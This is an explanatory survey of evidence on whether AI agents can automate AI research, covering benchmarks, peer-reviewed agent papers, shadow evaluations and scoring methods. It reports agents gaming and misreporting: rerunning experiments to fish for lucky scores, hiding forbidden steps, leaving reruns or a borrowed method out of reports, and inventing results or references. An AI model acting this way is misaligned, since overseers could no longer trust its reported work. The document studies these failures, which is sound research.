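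Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

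The researchers, however, could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top score about two and a half standard deviations above the average. The geometric mean also puts a single attempt at a severe disadvantage, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero, and only the agents could then find the weak benchmark and fix the method. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

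The study therefore shows that a long search with feedback beats a single proposal without it. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer test of who has better ideas would compare the agents' first proposals with the researchers', or let both sides revise. The team also tested whether human ideas help agents, by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 from directions the agents chose. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the results, perhaps because all the agents had read the same survey of published methods.

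An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, used training data that imitated the benchmarks, or hid a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs.

### MLS-Bench: closing off the easier routes

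In the experiments so far, agents could succeed by tuning or recombining existing methods. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to make these approaches less useful. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent may rewrite one component, such as the optimizer, while the length of training and the scoring code stay fixed. Where an agent could win by making the model bigger, the task limits model size. A method also has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets.

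The agent receives the complete code of at least three strong human methods, including the best one the team could reproduce. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 across the benchmark, below 50 because different methods score best on different measures.

The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, the one on Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, and the one on GPT-5.4 27.8. The Claude agent did score higher than the human methods in robotics (45.6 to 41.7) and in optimization and theory (50.1 to 41.3). But experts who read the agents' submissions found that most were recombined parts of the supplied methods, presented as new. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why the new components should help.

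Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for a new method with one that asked for engineering improvements. The Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents scored about the same with both, but the weaker models did better when asked for engineering improvements. In five tasks about training language models, agents could choose how to divide a computing budget among small and large experiments, but this freedom helped only the GPT-5.4 agent.

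Each agent could test its method only three times before submitting, far fewer than the hundreds of trials in the speedrun. When Lyu and colleagues allowed more attempts on some of the tasks, scores on the easier ones rose but soon levelled off, and scores on a hard one stayed below the best human method. When a search program was given results from only two of three settings, it held or raised the scores on those two while the score on the third fell. The five models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the gap to human methods may have narrowed.

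### InnovationEval: rediscovering a hidden method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested newer models on a single problem with a much larger budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. Epoch chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked agents that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new post-training method for the same purpose. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 processor-hours and no internet access. The score was the agent's gain over a strong existing method, divided by SDPO's gain over the same method.

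On a generous reading, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded gains from breaking the spirit of the task, the share fell to 15%. The method also seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents' reports made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores. The Fable 5 agent described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and the Sol agent left them out of its own. Both agents described their techniques at length, although the techniques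 had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which reduces the time such an agent would save.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO, even though the agent had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result, so they had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with it.

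InnovationEval sets a high standard because SDPO succeeded, while many human attempts at the same problem presumably failed. Nobody gave human researchers the same task and budget, so we don't know how often a good team would have reached even 15%. The test also covers only one invention, and Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 may have lowered that model's score.

### What the experiments support together

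There is strong evidence that agents can improve a training method against a fixed score. Several groups have found this with different models and problems, and some of the gains held up in reruns, on unfamiliar benchmarks or with larger models. The best results came when experiments took little compute and known techniques could still improve the score.

The evidence on whether agents can invent training methods is weaker, both for and against. Agents have not produced a method that experts recognise as both fundamentally new and as good as a leading human one. None appeared in Prime Intellect's novelty runs, the expert reviews in MLS-Bench or InnovationEval, which differed greatly in budget and design. But such inventions are rare among people too, and none of these experiments measured how often researchers with the same time and computers would succeed, so the results give little reason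 to think that agents are incapable of invention in principle.

These results suggest that agents lack experimental skill as well as originality. In InnovationEval, agents fell short even when they were shown the hidden method. In Prime Intellect's runs, the strongest models had much the same ideas as the others but pulled ahead by running better experiments. Progress in experimental skill could therefore raise scores considerably before agents invent anything.

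None of this completes the 2023 survey's task of running a study, because people chose both the problem and the measure of success. An agent that scores well on that measure may not have found anything that works elsewhere. The most convincing evidence that an agent had invented something would be other researchers adopting its method for models it was not developed on, as they did with Muon.

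## Answering an open research question

An agent with an open research question has to decide for itself:

- which hypotheses to test
- what evidence would settle them
- when to give up on an approach and start again.

Suppose the question is why training on computer code makes a language model better at arithmetic. Code may help because it contains a lot of numbers or because it teaches the model to work in steps. The agent needs an experiment that would come out differently in the two cases, such as training a model on code with the numbers removed. If that model gets no better at arithmetic, the agent still has to decide whether the numbers were what mattered or the experiment was too small to detect a gain.

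No program can score these decisions, so somebody has to read the resulting paper. Some developers have sent agents' papers to conference reviewers who didn't know which papers were AI-written. Other researchers have asked experts who had studied the same question to judge the work, knowing that an agent had done it.

### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested this first version on a topic of their own, how to reduce the energy use of programs that recommend films. They also had to supply working code for an experiment, a script for drawing graphs and some example ideas, though they had expected to supply only a prompt.

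Five of the system's twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy but used more computation. It checked whether ideas were new by searching for keywords, so it labelled a well-established training technique as novel. Several of its papers contained invented numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to that of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but they also called the system a significant leap because a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of a person's time.

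*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which writes its own starting code. The system proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes several versions of an experiment at once, repairs some of those that crash, and builds on the most promising. When the computing budget runs out, it writes the paper.

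The team gave this version the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and submitted three of the resulting papers with the organisers' consent. The workshop was about ideas that had unexpectedly failed. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One paper, reporting a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned for all three. The other two papers did not reach the threshold. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the first report of the experiment, reprints all three with the team's comments on the science and the code.

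The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so someone who submitted three typical papers would expect about two acceptances. The main conference accepted 32%, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of their three papers was good enough for it.

People also selected the papers. For the successful one, they picked one of 25 ideas, one of 8 experiments and one of 24 drafts. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code tested the hypothesis and whether the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues reply that nobody edited the paper, and that without the selection the system would still have produced it, along with many worse ones. That is a good argument that the system can write such a paper, but a person still had to determine which experiments were sound. Doing so is part of research, so the submission was not autonomous by the definition used here.

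### Zochi

Zochi, a system made by the company Intology, got further when ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main conference in 2025. The paper describes a method for jailbreaking language models over several turns of conversation. ACL 2025 received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 of them for the main conference, or about 20%.

Intology's announcement, *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, describes Zochi as operating autonomously but also lists work that people did. They reviewed the paper internally several times, checked all the results and code, and corrected minor writing and formatting errors. They also wrote the rebuttal (the reply to the reviewers' criticisms) without using Zochi.

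Yamada and colleagues, whose system competes with Zochi, describe a larger human role in Intology's experiments with peer review. They say people steered the experiments and made the figures. They also note that Zochi isn't openly available, which makes it hard to judge how often people stepped in.

Even by Intology's account, people did some work that affects acceptance. A rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, and checking the results before submission can catch an error before reviewers see it. The acceptance is good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work on a paper for a leading conference, but it doesn't show that the system could have got the paper accepted without help.

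### What an acceptance is worth

Reviewers at these conferences often disagree about human papers too. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Yamada and colleagues give the counts, leaving out withdrawn papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

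The committees disagreed on 203 of the 764 papers, or 27%. The second committee accepted 48% of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, and 17% of the 558 that the first had rejected. An acceptance is therefore informative, since it made acceptance by the other committee nearly three times as likely, but a single acceptance is a noisy measurement. Kirgis and colleagues, summarising this experiment and a similar one from 2014, report that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

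The noise matters more when papers are cheap to produce. Suppose a developer submits ten papers, each with a 17% chance of acceptance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

The 17% comes from human papers, many of which were nearly accepted, so a poor AI-written paper would have a lower chance. But even at 2% per paper, submitting fifty papers gives a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, and generating them at $15 each costs $750. A developer can then announce an acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

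Reports of AI-written papers should therefore say how many attempts there were. The AI Scientist's team did, and said it had submitted to no other venue. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* also reports that its agents tried four research ideas, three of which failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required the main author to be an AI system. The conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

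Reviewers also have only a few hours and may not be experts on the question. NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the question well, so they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the researchers who wrote it review the agent's paper as if for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the original findings were not yet public, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

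The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. If a researcher fine-tunes a model to sound cheerful, the difference between the new weights and the old ones,

Δ = W_cheerful − W_original,

is a direction in the space of all possible weights. The agent had to find out whether directions like this could be used to measure and control personas, whether they could be combined, and whether they affected behaviour that nobody had trained for.

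The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that takes table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows. If the new rows come from a different source, such as another hospital, its accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data has changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new rows and use something specific to this kind of model.

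For each question, the agent received some background but no hint about promising approaches. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could start subagents and have its drafts reviewed by a subagent and three outside AI tools. The runs lasted six days, including a one-day extension.

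The team intervened three times:

- It fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the sessions.
- It extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated as weak rejections.
- It asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the originals were very hard to read.

Fixing the bug only let the agents continue, but the other two interventions responded to the quality of the work, so a success would have needed a caveat about human help. Since that help could only have improved the papers, it doesn't weaken the negative result.

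The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't get past. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

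Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They were also interested in a minor result from the Personas agent. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

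### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures from the logs:

- Poor judgment of what a good paper needs. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the results as conclusive. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
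- Uncreative responses to problems. The AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and rarely redesigned an experiment.
- Failure to start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never looked for a seventh.
- Poor use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their model credits, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
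- Forgotten instructions. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The first three failures probably explain most of the result, because they involve the decisions that make research open-ended. They also made each other worse. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it after a weak experiment and moved to a safer one, until only the least interesting one was left. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, what remained was "narrower and less interesting".

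The team's members disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck with an early belief. The task may also have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to find an answer.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent failed in mostly the same ways. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses. By the time it began to test one on a larger scale, most of the money was gone. It improved on the first run in one respect, by finding a dataset in which the data had changed in the real world. The team doesn't report a score from the original authors for this run.

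An experiment in physics suggests that agents can sometimes revise their plans well. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that assess each other's work and can stop an investigation. Their first measurements agreed with their theory, but repeated checks showed that the signal had been drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive, changed the measurement procedure without loosening their criteria, and then confirmed the theory. However, this was a repair within one approach. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also make such repairs, but failed when they needed to replace the approach.

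### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a small sample, and both questions were hard. Agents might do better on questions that need less creativity. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but point out that the failures were consistent across five runs, including two early trials. But all five runs used the same two questions, so they are stronger evidence that agents reliably fail at these questions than that agents would fail at many others.

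The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There is a hint of this in Africa's review, where he wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The team replies that the papers were unambiguously poor and that it has released the reviews for others to check. It has also released the agent's paper and logs for the Personas question, but not for TabPFN, because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public.

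The AI reviews help a little here. They made many of the same criticisms as the experts without having seen the original papers, so the experts' objections were not just a matter of taste. But the AI reviewers mostly gave a weak reject where the experts gave a reject or a strong reject. The team thinks the AI reviews were too generous, though bias among the experts would produce the same difference. Only blind expert reviews could distinguish the two explanations.

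Some members of the team publicly hold that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. The team discloses this and recruited collaborators with other views. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future tests. That would be a better safeguard than disclosure, because the people most likely to notice a missed opportunity would be helping to set up the agent.

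A reader of their essay objected that an agent's ability to budget time and decide when work is good enough depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The rerun in Codex partly addresses this objection, although the team spent less effort adapting that scaffold. The OpenClaw bug also forced the Personas agent to restart its session five times and the TabPFN agent fourteen times. Each restart lost some of the agent's context. The two papers failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts, so the bug probably wasn't decisive.

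The test also left out the strongest model available, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research and the team was still seeking access to an unrestricted version. The team plans further tests with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and more papers, and the results could well change. In early trials without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 produced much worse papers. Extended reasoning improved its literature review and writing, but the same basic failures remained.

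### ResearchArena: 117 papers and their files

A larger study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more freedom and much smaller budgets. Three agents received only a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and chose their own questions. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

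The team first had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, score the agents' papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025 from 0 to 10 by reading only the text. The team then looked at the code and results files behind the agents' papers and checked whether the references existed.

| | Average AI score | AI review favoured acceptance | Results didn't match files | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
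| Human papers, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | – | – |
| Human papers, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | – | – |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 41% | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 5% | 77% | 72% |

The AI reviewer gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as a typical human submission. But in nearly a third of them, the reported results didn't match the agent's own files, which the reviewer couldn't have detected because it was given only the text. It was also poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, while the AI reviewer's average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25.

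When AI reviewers could inspect the files as well, all three agents' scores dropped. Codex was the most honest agent, but many of its experiments were too small to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, though no conference reviewed them. The agents also had far less money than those in the shadow evaluations, and used older models.

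In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent Google system on 107 problems from recent papers and report that it beat the published human result on 86 of them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.7, above the average for accepted human papers. But that reviewer's scores differ little between accepted and rejected papers, so this is weak evidence that a conference would accept the system's papers.

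More impressively, the team's audit found that the reported scores could be reproduced from the code and that none of 1,814 references was invented, so ScientistTwo seems to have avoided the worst flaws in ResearchArena. But each research problem came with a published result to beat, which makes the work closer to a fixed-score task than to an open question.

### A community of 936 agents

The largest experiment, described in the November 2026 preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, let agents build on each other's work. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that people provided the computers, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Most of the experiments used open language models with at most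 14 billion weights.

Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, without being told who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans, though Maier points out that their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

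Another reason to be cautious about these ratings is that the judges read only the text. The same project tested 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled.

A second comparison, in continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones), relied less on overall impressions. The project compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the best existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves.

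The comparison favours the human papers, because conferences had already filtered out the weaker ones, but the agents' studies were unfiltered. A fair test would use a random sample of human submissions. Conferences select for novelty, so the true gap is probably smaller, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 90% and 20%.

The agents also had trouble interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, the same mistake the TabPFN agent made. They were better at correcting concrete errors. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 issued public corrections to their own claims before their studies came out. When an editor turned the referees' major criticisms into code and ran it on the original data, the main conclusion no longer held in 77 of 156 cases.

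### What the survey's third task requires

The task in the 2023 survey was to carry out a study that would help answer a one-sentence question and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, all without further human input. "Could accept" might mean only that the paper has a realistic chance of getting past the reviewers, or it might mean that experts who checked the experiments would still recommend the paper because it deserves acceptance.

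Zochi comes closest on the lenient reading. A leading conference accepted its paper in 2025, about seventeen years before 2042, the survey's date for even odds. But people checked the work and answered the reviewers, so it does not meet the condition on human input. The AI Scientist's paper needed no editing, but only a workshop accepted it, and people had picked it from a larger set.

A leading lab could probably do the task in this lenient sense. It would have a year to build the system, could produce thousands of papers, and could let a program choose which to submit. Reviewers are inconsistent enough that there would be a good chance of at least one being accepted. This version of the task therefore hardly tests whether the system can do research.

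The survey's wording supports the stricter reading, because it also requires the study to help answer the question. No agent has publicly met that standard. In the shadow evaluations, the agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had generous budgets and much more guidance than one sentence, but made no substantial progress on either question, and the experts rejected both papers. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on the one question it was given. ResearchArena and the 936-agent project also suggest that agents fall short of the standard, but their evidence is weaker because they used small experiments and relied heavily on AI judges.

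These failures don't rule out that a lab could build such a system within a year, which is what the survey meant by feasible. The agents had reasonable first ideas and could run the experiments, but they needed better judgment about when an experiment was too weak to trust and when to try something else. Nobody has yet reported the same test with a model that is clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol and not restricted by its developer.

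## Judging partial success

The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments competently but still wrote papers that experts rejected. Many attempts partly succeed like this, because a research task has many steps and an agent can go wrong at any of them. Suppose a replication has 20 steps and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. It would get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) and all 20 wrong almost never, so about 88% of attempts would be partial successes.

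Researchers have four main ways of giving such attempts a number:

- A weighted rubric splits the task into requirements and adds up those the attempt meets.
- Tiers sort attempts into categories such as "reproduced" and "partial".
- The share of the gap recovered compares the agent's improvement with that of a reference solution.
- The expenditure horizon compares the agent's improvement with what people would achieve for the same money.

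### PaperBench

The best-known rubric test is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025. It asks agents to replicate 20 papers that ICML selected for special mention in 2024, without using the authors' code. The team chose papers with substantial experiments that fit on one machine and need no closed models. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

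The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric. It has to write all the code and a script that runs the experiments. The evaluators then run that script on a clean machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This splits into one requirement per contribution, and each of those splits again, until an expert could check every requirement at the end of a branch in under 15 minutes. These end points are called leaves. The 20 papers have 8,316 of them, from 69 for the simplest rubric to 1,963 for the largest. There are three kinds:

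- Code leaves (3,674) ask whether the agent's code appears to implement something correctly, such as a particular way of scoring answers.
- Execution leaves (4,076) ask whether the script actually ran a given experiment.
- Result leaves (566) ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for example that removing one component lowers the score.

A leaf scores 1 if the attempt meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the ones directly below it. If those have scores s₁, s₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the score is

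(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Repeating this at each level up the tree gives the replication score at the top. The weights reflect how important each requirement is compared with its neighbours, regardless of how hard it is to meet.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used only result leaves, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other two kinds to give agents credit for progress towards a result. Code leaves alone would not have been enough either, because you can rarely be sure that code is correct without running it.

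### How the weights change a score

Suppose a paper claims that a new optimizer trains an image classifier to higher accuracy than an old one. Its rubric has three branches: code (weight 6), execution (weight 2) and results (weight 2). An agent writes all the code correctly, but the training crashes on the clean machine. Its score is

(6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 60%.

If the AI system had written the new optimizer (weight 2 within the code branch) but not the old one (weight 1), the code branch would have scored 2/3 and the whole attempt 40%.

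Another agent writes the same code and gets every experiment to run, but its version of the new optimizer does worse than the old one. It scores 80%, even though its central result contradicts the paper. The next table shows how both attempts' scores change with the weights.

| Weights (code, execution, results) | Code written, training crashes | Everything runs, results fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2 | 60% | 80% |
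| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2, 2, 6 | 20% | 40% |

Neither agent has replicated the finding, whichever of these weightings is used. A scoring rule can reflect this by capping the score at, say, 30% unless the agent reproduces the central result. Choosing the cap also takes judgment, but readers can see and dispute a single cap more easily than hundreds of separate weights.

### PaperBench's scores

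Each agent had 12 hours and one A10, a modest graphics processor, and attempted every paper three times. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Most of the models often stopped early, so the team built a second scaffold that kept them working until time ran out. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

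For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and only the best attempt continued after the first week. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%. This comparison favours the people, because it uses the best of three human attempts but the average of o1's runs. The o1 agent was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

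The scores for each kind of leaf are more revealing than the totals:

| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, second scaffold, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, second scaffold, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The agents earned nearly all their points by writing code. The scripts they submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours, so most can't have contained the full experiments. Even the best human attempts, which scored 41.4%, matched few of the results, so the score shouldn't be read as the share of findings replicated.

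These models are long out of date, but later scores are not always comparable with theirs. A full evaluation of o1 cost about $8,000 in model fees, so Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code leaves and never runs the code. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). Later work has used Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used a subset of it and limited its agents to an hour. Comparing a Code-Dev score with the original 21.0% would make an agent look much better than it is.

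### Tiers

A total of 60% can come from many different combinations of requirements. A tier is easier to interpret, because it has a written condition. In RECLAIM, where agents try to reproduce one number from each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues used these:

| Grade | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | The right experiment ran and the result was within the tolerance, with minor caveats at most | Reproduced |
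| 6–7 | The right experiment ran, but the result missed the tolerance or a doubt about the method remained | Partial |
| 2–5 | The experiment was off target, unfinished or never properly started | Not reproduced |
| 1 | Nothing showed that any code ran | Unverifiable |
| 0 | The agent broke the rules seriously, for instance by copying the number from the paper | Disqualified |

When agents had to train the model themselves, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reached at least a partial result in 22 of 33 runs (67%). Nine of those 22 were full reproductions, and the other 13 (39% of all runs) were partial.

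The agents differed more in how often they achieved at least partial results than in how often they achieved full reproductions. The rate of at least partial results ranged from 27% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 70% for Muse Spark 1.2, while the rate of full reproductions ranged from 15% to 27%. Salunkhe and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger agents get further even when they don't finish.

Averaging tiers removes their main advantage. On the papers with everything released, Muse Spark 1.2 had a higher average grade than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (5.47 to 5.29) but reproduced fewer papers (9 to 14). Which agent did better depends on whether a reader cares about finished reproductions or typical progress.

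### The share of the gap recovered

For fixed-score tasks, researchers often report the share of the gap recovered. It depends on the starting point and the reference solution as well as on the agent's score, so whoever chooses those two can change the share a great deal. Suppose an agent's model ends up at 70% accuracy:

| Starting point | Reference | Agent | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
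| 40% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 72% | 70% | 83% |
| 40% | 72% | 70% | 94% |

An agent's result looks better with a weaker starting point, because the agent gets credit for easy gains, and with a weaker reference, because the hard gains it failed to make no longer count. In the last row, both changes together make a middling result look almost complete.

PostTrainBench shows the effect with real numbers. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent's average of 23.2% was 36% of the way from the untrained base models to the official versions (51.1%). Measured from the 18.1% that the base models reached with a few solved problems in their prompts, the agent recovered only

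(23.2 − 18.1) / (51.1 − 18.1) ≈ 15%.

The share is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the reference score is two points above the starting score, a one-point gain from luck would close half the gap. Readers need all three scores, and the uncertainty in each, to interpret the share.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon, from July 2026, takes cost into account. METR plotted the improvements that agents and people made to the NanoGPT speedrun against spending, then looked for the point where the two lines cross, which is the budget at which both would make the same improvement. For the agents' line, it took each solution reported as an improvement and reran it at least 40 times.

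The human line, at $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, is a rougher estimate. The two contributors METR interviewed recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and corrected for the fact that it tended to guess too low.

Suppose an agent makes training 1.2% faster for $1,000 and then gets stuck. People would need to spend 1.2 × $2,500 = $3,000 to do the same, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. The horizon would also be $3,000 if the agent had spent only $100. For agents that level off early, the horizon depends on how far they get and depends little on what they spend. Someone deciding whether to use them would care more about the saving, which is $2,000 for the $1,000 agent and $2,900 for the $100 agent.

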